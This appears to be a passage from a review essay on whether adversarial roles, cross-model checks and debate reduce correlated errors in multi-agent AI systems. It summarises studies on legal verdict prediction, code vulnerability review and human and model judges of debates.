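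McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two agents were wrong on the same records in a system that sorts network activity by threat severity. One agent was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other compared each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data; neither was a language model. Each was wrong on a little under 20% of 82,332 records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, a correlation (φ) of 0.612. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the cases the system got wrong, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements would not have seen those errors.

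McDonnell and colleagues emphasise the more alarming figure that 90.6% of the cases where the system underestimated a threat occurred when the agents agreed. But whenever the agents disagreed, the system used the more serious of the two ratings, which removed nearly all such errors from the disagreements. Judging by their figures, the share would have been about 40% without this rule. The rule is a good way to use disagreement when a missed threat is worse than a false alarm, but it can't catch threats that both agents miss.

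They also found that a larger random forest was slightly more accurate, disagreed less with the other agent and had a higher φ. This fits what Kim and Goel found in language models, though the changes were small and the researchers had also reduced the number of data features.

When language models read each other's work, the discussion can make their errors correlated. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) measures this by how many independent votes a group is worth. Three agents are worth three votes if their errors are independent, and one vote if they are always right or wrong together. After debating for twelve rounds, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. Ji gives only one φ for each pair of roles, and the agents in Ji's experiment read each other's arguments before their final verdicts, so discussion may account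 for some of the correlation there too.

Discussion can still improve accuracy. On WiCE, Ji's panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could see the previous round and 78.8% when they couldn't. But agents can become more correlated even as they correct each other, which makes their agreement after discussion much weaker evidence than the same agreement beforehand.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, from software review. One agent wrote code for 280 security-related tasks, and four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. All five ran on the same model. In each of five rounds, the reviewers scored the code from 1 to 5 on its readiness for use, and the first agent revised it. A separate program then searched the code for vulnerabilities.

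The process reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. The reviewers' scores also moved closer together and changed less from round to round. But some types of vulnerability became more common in the code that the reviewers approved, with an average score of at least 3. One let an attacker redirect users to another website, and another let an attacker insert false log entries. The same types became more common with several different models.

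Some of this convergence is expected, because good reviewers should agree more as the code improves. Rising scores also let more code pass the threshold, so the number of approved vulnerabilities can increase even if the code isn't getting worse. Only one of the four reviewers was assigned to find security flaws, and a high readability score raised the average without being evidence that the code was safe. Ganesh and colleagues still show that a panel can approve code with flaws that a simple scanning program finds.

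Agents assigned to opposite sides of a debate can't agree on the verdict, but they can still share premises that neither disputes. A judge will naturally treat those premises as settled, assuming that one side would have attacked any weak one. That assumption is sound if the opponent would have noticed the weakness, but two copies of one model may both miss it. The judge may therefore be most easily misled by the premises they share.

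### Changing the role, the model or the evidence

A developer who wants a more independent second agent can change its role, run it on another model, or give it different evidence. Changing the role is easiest, and Ji's results suggest that the effect of doing so ranges from almost nothing to a large drop in correlation, depending on the task.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the effect of changing the model. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. A program, not a model, checked whether each agent broke any of the task's rules. The first agent always ran on a Mistral model. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a model from another company.

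| Second agent's model | φ | Tasks where both failed, out of those where either did | First agent's failures that the second repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.916 | 90% | 92% |
| Smaller model, same company | 0.747 | 74% | 97% |
| Model from another company | 0.817 | 79% | 87% |

(The last column follows from the counts that Bhardwaj and colleagues report.)

The smaller Mistral model was the worst check on the first agent, failing on 97% of the tasks where the first agent had failed, even though its φ was the lowest, which suggests the most independence. Its φ was low because it failed on about half of all tasks, including many that the first agent got right. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about this problem and prefer the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to differences in error rates. By the odds ratio, both alternatives were less correlated with the first agent than a copy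 was, and switching to a different company's model made no reliable difference beyond that of switching models.

The second agent worked from the first one's output, so it may have inherited some of the first one's failures. But the researchers also tested setups in which the agents never saw each other's work, and copies of one model again failed on the same tasks more often than different models did. Even so, the model from another company repeated 87% of the first agent's failures. Some tasks were probably hard for every model.

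Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Part of this may be because the models share a grading standard that is stricter or more lenient than people's, since on rating scales they agreed more with each other than with the human labels. When McDonnell and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour agent with another kind of classifier, phi fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on the network data but rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on hospital readmissions. When Ganesh and colleagues mixed models from different families,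 some vulnerabilities still grew.

Giving agents different evidence is the best-supported approach in theory, but it has been measured the least. If agents share a file that contains a false statement or lacks a crucial document, all of them may go wrong, whatever their roles. In Sion and April's software test, a fresh context helped and a different provider didn't. This fits the argument, but they measured faults found, not whether the agents' mistakes were correlated. Ji also recommends giving agents different evidence, but only as a hypothesis.

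Giving the agents different evidence can also lower φ without helping. If each agent gets a different half of the file, they will err on different cases because each lacks different information, but both will probably be wrong more often than an agent with the whole file. The second agent should therefore get everything the first one has, plus something extra, such as a search tool or the text of the law.

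When agents share evidence, warning all of them that it might be wrong may help more than adding a separate verifier. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a one-sentence warning that the supplied information might be unreliable. When every agent had received a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier that spoke just before the vote didn't help, perhaps because the agents had already stated their answers.

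Based on these experiments, I would rank using a different model above assigning a different persona, but not above assigning a sceptical role in general. For gaps that all the agents share, giving them extra evidence is the most promising option. This ranking is tentative because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

 

A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers would first run an agent with no role on a few hundred cases with known answers. They would then run several alternatives on the same cases, without showing them the first agent's answers: a plain repeat, a sceptical role, another model of similar accuracy, and the original model with an extra source. For each alternative, they would count the cases it gets right that the first agent got wrong, and the cases it gets wrong that the first agent got right. Phi combines these two counts, but reporting them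 separately would reveal a sceptic that only rejects more or a weak model that only fails more.

For forced-side debate, researchers would count the points on a lawyers' list that both sides missed, instead of wrong verdicts. Detecting an effect as small as the one Coburn and colleagues found would take thousands of cases. A few hundred would confirm a drop like the one Ji found on WiCE, where the sceptic appears to have repeated fewer than half of the advocate's errors.

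## Whether an assigned opponent finds errors or only shifts the verdict

Adding a defence lawyer to a system that convicts too many innocent people will probably reduce false convictions. The lawyer may point out real weaknesses in the case, or their objections may make the judge more reluctant to convict anyone. Suppose a judge tries 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, first alone and then with one of two lawyers. All the numbers are invented.

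| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90 | 60 | 65% | 1.03 |
| With lawyer A | 90 | 25 | 82.5% | 1.96 |
| With lawyer B | 64 | 25 | 69.5% | 1.03 |

Both lawyers save 35 innocent people from conviction, but lawyer B also gets 26 guilty people acquitted, while lawyer A gets none. Balanced accuracy still improves somewhat with lawyer B, because the judge previously convicted far too readily and almost any move towards a more moderate conviction rate helps.

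The last column removes that effect. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of guilty people convicted and F is the false guilty rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling guilty people from innocent people. A higher c means the judge needs stronger evidence to convict. Lawyer B raises c from −0.77 to 0.16 and leaves d′ unchanged. The formulas assume that the evidence against each group follows a bell curve of the same width, so a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates is only a rough guide.

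### What an instruction to refute changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to 13 models that had to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, varying the instructions that came before each request. All 13 models refused more readily when the instructions emphasised refusing than when they emphasised answering. The type of instruction explained about 29% of the variation in the threshold that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in d′. Refusing a request isn't the same as finding an error, and the three most advanced models received at most 30 requests each. Still, it seems easier for a prompt to make a model refuse more often than to make it better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

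Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested more directly how an instruction to refute affects verdicts. They used AI models to look for errors in medical notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same consultations. Other models then reviewed each suspected error. On a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% when told to refute each one if that was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to review them as an informal reader would before signing the note. Switching from the first instruction to the second changed 902 verdicts from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected.

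A change in threshold alone could produce this pattern, but the instruction also seems to have changed what counted as an error. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the strict review panel upheld 4.3%.

The strict review produced a reliable list but rejected real errors along with false ones, so neither standard was simply better. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked 33 findings that the strict panel had accepted and agreed with 32. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors, though those 13 came from the rejected findings that the panel had rated as important.

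The panel also upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and other measured values, which it could check against the transcript. An agent with the same instruction could easily dismiss a complaint that both briefs on the late packaging machine left out Article 47, because it can nearly always argue that a brief didn't need to mention something.

An opponent's objections also give the judge more to read, which alone may affect the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations and varied how much detail the models were shown about the steps behind each one. The reviewers caught nearly all errors even with more detail, but one reviewer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models hardly changed, so this may be mostly a problem with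 weaker reviewers.

### A defence lawyer at every stage

Jaehoon Jeong and Jay-Yoon Lee built a system around an assigned defence lawyer, which they describe in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They argue that models lean towards guilt because they learn from court judgments that tell the facts as the prosecution sees them. In their system, one model plays both the judge and the lawyer. It works through three questions from criminal law in countries such as Germany and South Korea:

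1. Offence: does the conduct meet the definition of the crime?
2. Unlawfulness: did the person have a justification, such as self-defence?
3. Culpability: can the court hold the person responsible, or were they, for example, insane?

At each stage, the judge gives a first view, the lawyer argues for the defence, and the judge decides again. The lawyer may answer "No Objection" if it finds nothing to say, and the judge should adopt only the points that fit the facts. An acquittal at any stage ends the case. The final prompt presents the judge's own first view as the prosecution's, which may make that view easier to abandon.

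Jeong and Lee tested the system on 3,412 real Korean cases, 2,121 of which had ended in acquittal. Their baseline used the same model (Qwen-2.5-7B), three questions and structured summary of the facts, but no lawyer. They also tested a form of round-table debate.

| Korean cases, Qwen | False guilty rate | Guilty people acquitted | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.49% | 9.99% | 52.8% | 0.27 |
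| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% | 76.0% | 1.45 |
| Round-table debate | 42.95% | 5.34% | 75.9% | 1.79 |

(The last two columns follow from the published error rates.)

The baseline convicted nearly everyone and was barely better than guessing. OBJECTION did much better, and the rise in d′ suggests that the improvement was more than a shifted threshold. But round-table debate achieved the same balanced accuracy and a higher d′ without assigning anyone a side. Jeong and Lee report no test on the Korean cases that removes only the lawyer, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that role.

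The results for other models are less consistent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the false guilty rate rose from 36.73% to 46.39%, while the share of guilty people acquitted fell from 45.08% to 19.05%. The overall result is better, but the verdicts shifted towards conviction, the opposite of what a defence lawyer should cause. With GPT-4.1 mini, the false guilty rate fell only from 59.71% to 58.46%, and round-table debate did better, at 54.92%. The system's score for naming the correct legal ground for a verdict did improve, from 0.08 to 0.34. Jeong and Lee don't give the share of guilty people that GPT-4.1 mini acquitted, so its balanced accuracy is unknown.

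### Taking the lawyer out

Jeong and Lee removed the lawyer on two Chinese datasets, ELAM and CAIL, in which the innocent cases are synthetic rewrites of real cases. They also replaced the lawyer with a neutral critic, and added the lawyer to LJPIV, a model they had fine-tuned with other researchers' method to recognise innocence.

| System (Qwen) | ELAM: false guilty rate | ELAM: guilty acquitted | ELAM: balanced accuracy | CAIL: false guilty rate | CAIL: guilty acquitted | CAIL: balanced accuracy |
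|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OBJECTION | 23.20% | 21.60% | 77.6% | 10.71% | 33.93% | 77.7% |
| Lawyer removed | 38.80% | 2.00% | 79.6% | 27.86% | 37.14% | 67.5% |
| Neutral critic instead of lawyer | 56.40% | 2.00% | 70.8% | 55.71% | 5.71% | 69.3% |
| LJPIV alone | 47.60% | 2.40% | 75.0% | 9.29% | 27.14% | 81.8% |
| LJPIV with lawyer | 0.40% | 99.60% | 50.0% | 0.00% | 98.93% | 50.5% |

On ELAM, adding the lawyer lowered balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 77.6% and d′ from 2.34 to 1.52. The lawyer protected some innocent people from conviction, but it got an even larger share of guilty people acquitted. On CAIL, it reduced both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, as an opponent that finds real weaknesses should, and raised d′ from 0.92 to 1.66. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that "shifts where the decision boundary sits", which fits the ELAM result but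 understates the improvement on CAIL.

They take the neutral critic's poor performance as evidence that the lawyer's role matters, not just the presence of a second agent. The critic did worse than the lawyer on both datasets. With the critic, the system also convicted far more innocent people than it did with no second agent, so this particular critic seems to have encouraged the judge to convict. A better critic might have narrowed the gap with the lawyer.

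The fine-tuned model, LJPIV, acquitted 2.40% of guilty people on ELAM when it worked alone and 99.60% when the lawyer was added. Jeong and Lee suggest that LJPIV had already learned to look for signs of innocence and that the lawyer amplified that tendency. The same lawyer can therefore help one judge and make another much worse. LJPIV's false guilty rate with the lawyer was 0.40%, which would be misleading if reported without the false acquittal rate.

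Some software checkers also reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch, about a third of 222 checkers rejected every test case, right or wrong, and that third caused more than 93% of all false rejections.

Jeong and Lee also tried a softer lawyer. Based on their published scores, balanced accuracy with this lawyer works out to about 82% on ELAM, higher than with the strict lawyer or no lawyer, but about 70% on the Korean cases, compared with 76% for the strict lawyer. A developer would have to tune the lawyer's tone for each kind of case, using cases with known answers.

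### Are false convictions worse?

Jeong and Lee give a moral defense of accepting more false acquittals to reduce false convictions. They say that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected, and they quote the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They add that false convictions fell by much more than false acquittals rose.

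The first claim is too simple, since appeal courts do overturn convictions and many countries restrict retrials after an acquittal. But most people would agree that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and the trade-off on the Korean cases looks good compared with the baseline. The false guilty rate fell by 68 percentage points, while the share of guilty people acquitted rose by 21 points.

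The lawyer's own effect on ELAM is harder to defend. It lowered the share of innocent people found guilty by 15.6 points and raised the share of guilty people acquitted by 19.6 points. ELAM has about as many innocent people as guilty ones. If 90 of every 100 defendants were guilty instead, the lawyer would save 1.6 innocent people and free 17.6 guilty ones. That is about 11 guilty people freed for each innocent person saved, slightly worse than the ten-to-one ratio in the maxim.

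The moral argument also supports a higher threshold for conviction, which a developer could set without a lawyer by asking the judge how likely guilt is and convicting only when the answer is high. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the ELAM system without a lawyer could match the full system's false guilty rate while acquitting only about 5% of guilty people instead of 21.6%. This is a rough estimate, and small models may not give useful probabilities, but the lawyer should be judged against this alternative.

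Many of the false acquittals may have had little to do with persuasion. Jeong and Lee examined Qwen's 404 false acquittals on the Korean cases and found that 370 happened at the first stage. In about 68% of those 370, the judge reasoned that the conduct met the definition of the crime but gave the opposite verdict. A more capable model should make this mistake less often. However, the same mistake could have produced some of the correct acquittals by accident, and Jeong and Lee don't report checking those.

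The lawyer's arguments seem to have been good. Korean investigators rated arguments from 50 cases without knowing which system had written them, and gave the lawyer an average of 4.42 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the debating agents. But a good defence argument can be made in many cases where the defendant is guilty.

### Two nearly identical pieces of code

Software offers a neater way to test whether a system can tell flawed code from safe code or just leans towards one verdict. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) used 435 pairs of functions that share at least 80% of their text, one with a security flaw and one without. Its main score counts only the pairs in which a system judges both functions correctly, so a system that calls everything safe scores zero.

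The VulTrial system is a mock court in which one agent lists suspected flaws, another acts as the code's author and defends it, a third summarises the arguments and a fourth decides. In the best version, which used GPT-4o, removing the defender cut the share of function pairs judged correctly from 22.07% to 14.48%. The defender therefore helped the system tell the two functions in each pair apart.

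Making the defender more combative didn't help. Widyasari and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct outputs from 50 pairs, which raised its ratio of disputed to conceded suspected flaws from 1:2 to 4:1. The system then called both functions safe in 72.18% of pairs, up from 28.74%, and judged 11.95% of pairs correctly, down from 18.62%. Based on the published figures, d′ was 0.18 before the change and 0.19 after it, so the extra opposition shifted the threshold but barely changed the system's ability to tell flawed functions from safe ones.

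The original defender may have been useful because it often conceded. Its objections, like an open critic's, carried some information, while objections from a defender that disputes nearly everything carry much less.

*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Three expert agents raised false alarms on 119 of 130 harmless code samples. Adding an adversarial verifier that compared their claims with the code reduced this to 78. The system still caught every vulnerable sample, so the drop in false alarms didn't come from missing more vulnerabilities. But the comparison is between a verifier and no verifier, so it doesn't show that the adversarial role caused the gain.

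### Opposed agents and a logic solver

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) present LexGuard in *Which Changes Matter?*. The system predicts which articles of Chinese criminal law apply to a case, and it combines opposed agents with a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The researchers first had models translate the law into logical rules. A rule might require an intentional act, a certain level of harm and the absence of an exception. For each case, a prosecution agent and a defence agent each extract facts and propose articles, and they debate articles that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud. Finally, a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, rejects every article whose conditions the facts don't meet.

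The researchers removed one component at a time. The table shows the results for articles that define specific crimes. Precision is the share of predicted articles that apply, recall is the share of applicable articles that the system predicted, and F1 combines the two.

| System (GPT-5.2) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LexGuard | 80.98 | 77.04 | 78.96 |
| Without the attorney module | 74.22 | 65.53 | 69.60 |
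| Without the debate over similar articles | 74.30 | 61.79 | 67.47 |
| Without the solver | 66.70 | 56.14 | 60.97 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 65.45 | 75.00 | 69.90 |

Removing the solver lowered F1 by 18 points, leaving the roles and the debate considerably worse than GPT-5.2 alone. When the attorney was removed instead, F1 fell by 9 points, to about the level of GPT-5.2 alone. The system seems to need both the agents and the solver, since the agents propose articles and the solver removes the ones that don't fit.

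The full system is more precise than GPT-5.2 alone and has slightly higher recall, so it discriminates better. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-5.2 alone has an F1 of 75.53 in the paper's main comparison on the same dataset, which would shrink LexGuard's lead from 9 points to 3.5.

It is also unclear whether the attorney helps because it takes the other side. Removing the attorney lowers recall by more than 11 points, but a second agent with no side might find extra articles too. The printed prompt for the defence agent's choice of articles includes the instruction to "support the prosecution's position". This may be a mistake in the appendix, since the prompt for extracting facts does call for a defence. But if the experiments used the prompt as printed, both agents chose articles for the prosecution, and the gain can't have come from choosing articles for opposite sides.

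A more serious problem is that both agents in the worked example, including the one that is supposed to defend the accused, report previous convictions that are not in the printed case file. The case concerns a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. The file mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no criminal conviction. The solver then confirms that the article on repeat offenders applies, which means a heavier punishment.

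The solver's logic was sound, but it can only test the law against the facts it receives, so it couldn't catch the error of treating a detention as a conviction. The opponent could have objected, as any competent defence lawyer would have, but it made the same error.

### Eighty agents and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month of using agents to find defects in encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ programming standard. One agent argued that a suspected defect was real, while two others tried to refute the claim without seeing that argument. Suspected defects that survived went to a larger group, then to a practical test, and finally to a model from another company.

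In an early attempt to find vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents endorsed one that didn't exist, including ten reviewers assigned to examine it. All had accepted the same wrong assumption about how the software behaves. An agent with a fresh context then showed that the vulnerability wasn't real by running the software on three test cases. After this, Agarwal made practical tests a required stage.

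The agents also unanimously made the opposite error, rejecting a real defect in lcms2, a colour-management library, because it seemed impractical to trigger. Agarwal overrode the decision, and an agent with a different task showed that the defect mattered. The defect later received a number in the public register of vulnerabilities.

The review rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected security defects, or 79%. It rejected 25 of 30 on two projects that used the finished procedure. The whole effort, including the work on C++, yielded four registered vulnerabilities, eight accepted but unregistered security fixes, one accepted correction to the C++ standard, five editorial corrections and three compiler bugs. Outside maintainers accepted many of these, which is better evidence than another model's approval.

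A high rejection rate doesn't show that the refuters could tell real defects from false ones. If the 135 rejected candidates had included 30 real defects, the list of successes would look the same. Agarwal acknowledges that the study didn't measure how many real defects the review missed. The study also didn't remove stages one at a time to test their effects, and the procedure changed during the work. One person with expertise in the field chose the targets and ran the whole study. Agarwal therefore doesn't present the results as a controlled estimate of what the method achieves.

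The refuters may still have been useful. They removed most candidates before anyone had to run a test, which saves a lot of work if the rejections are mostly right. The model from another company rejected only about five more candidates, or 3% of all rejections. But the OpenSSL case shows why a vote among refuters can't replace a test. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI agents in economic theory, makes the same point about proofs: a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it, because the verifier may share the proposer's mistake.

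### When an opponent is enough

An opponent helps the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones when it points out something specific that the judge overlooked and can check. The defence lawyer may have done this on CAIL, and the original defender in VulTrial seems to have done it for code. It also helps if the opponent can concede. Elasky and colleagues found something similar with open critics, which redid the work themselves in nearly all of their correct reviews and usually adopted the proposer's framing when they approved a wrong answer.

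When the agents share a false assumption, more opposition won't correct it. Someone has to check the assumption directly by running the software, reading the statute or looking for the conviction in the file. A developer should also check evidence outside the debate when the opponent would have objected to any answer, as the combative defender in VulTrial nearly always did.

A program isn't necessarily a better check than an agent, however. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) compared the two in a system that tests software security. Over 40 runs, the program's rule for dismissing false findings dismissed nothing, while verifier agents dismissed 29 findings. Simpler automatic rules had wrongly discarded five genuine findings, and the agents restored three of them. The full system kept 76 of 81 genuine findings, or 94%. That fell short of the standard the researchers had set in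 advance, because 81 findings were too few to rule out a true rate below 90%.

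## Whether judges decide better after hearing both sides

A judge can ignore a real error that an opponent has found, or believe a baseless objection. Early experiments on whether debate improves the final verdict gave conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with both people and weaker models as judges, and their judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Elasky and colleagues point out that this suggests some of the advantage came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks such as mathematics and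 code, where the judge saw everything. Debate had a smaller lead over consultancy on these tasks and was often no better than letting the judge answer alone.

A debate can help a judge who hasn't read a long file just by pulling out the relevant pages. If the judge has already read the file, the debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, which is harder.

### Five pairings with an open critic

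Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a proposer defends its solution to a problem, an open critic running on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a side it would reject. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

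Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. The formula for each is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the earlier example of 100 legal answers, the judge who approves everything gets an F1 score of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. The careful judge gets 0.83 and 0.55, which average to 0.69.

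The table's last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when reaching the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
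| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped on three pairings. It made no measurable difference on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions (the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

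Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the split. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and better at checking solutions than at producing them. All five pairings met the second condition, but on the two without a gain, the critic's verdicts were about as good as those the judge gave after seeing only the solution.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself much less often once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence, although it could have run the critic's counterexample.

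In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict without a judge. The judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but nobody told these critics to mislead anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judges would handle dishonest critics.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique takes less compute and seems to work as well, at least when the verdicts aren't used for training.

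Debate also adds less when the judge already does well without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, apparently because the judge stopped overruling correct solutions. Debate scores hardly moved, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. A better prompt or a better judge therefore provided some of the same benefit as a critic. Adding a second consultant instead made no reliable difference on one pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points on another.

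Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so we can't tell which condition matters. The task could be part of the explanation, since both logic pairings succeeded but only one of the three code pairings did. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. A property unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successes on top, and Elasky and colleagues looked at several properties before settling on the gap between critic and judge. They reasonably call the result a hypothesis.

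The hypothesis is also about critics who choose their side. Elasky and colleagues say their test doesn't carry over cleanly to debates with assigned positions, where the judge can learn nothing from the opponent's disagreement alone.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues assigned sides to the debaters in their 2026 experiments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The debaters argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. They picked a statement, read the debate and picked again.

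The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five conditions, but the headline result comes from only one, which had 92 people. The number who answered correctly in that condition rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues ran a similar comparison a year earlier with claims about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 fact-checked claims over 896 sessions. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and the participants could ask questions.

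| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both experiments favour debate, but the gains are modest. In the debate group of 92 people, 57.6% chose correctly, with a rough 95% interval of 47% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so this group alone doesn't show that people who read a debate do better than chance. The group had also started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Adding two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, gives better evidence. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%,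 calculated from the published percentages. That rise is harder to attribute to luck, though about four in ten people still chose the false statement after reading both sides.

The discussions afterwards made no reliable difference, but combining people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read a debate and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. A judge's confidence after a debate seems to be a better guide to the right answer than an advocate's. Among people who were at least 75% sure, 74% were right.

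Rahman and colleagues report that, after the session, people with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap was larger in the mainstream group mainly because consultancy made that group's judgments worse.

The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, by design, and it was good at it. Among people who began with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. Across all sessions, judges who heard a correct consultant ended up right 84% of the time, and those who heard an incorrect one 37%. Debate led to 70.1%. If people kept responding in the same way, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the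 time:

0.84 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.30 ≈ 0.70

My own calculation is rough, since people might trust a consultant more once they learned that it was usually right. But it suggests that debate mainly helps a judge whose adviser is unreliable. If a developer's single agent is right nine times out of ten, making a second agent argue for the other answer could lower accuracy.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one side. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

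### Models as judges

The results for model judges are less consistent. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models without telling them what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no reliable change.

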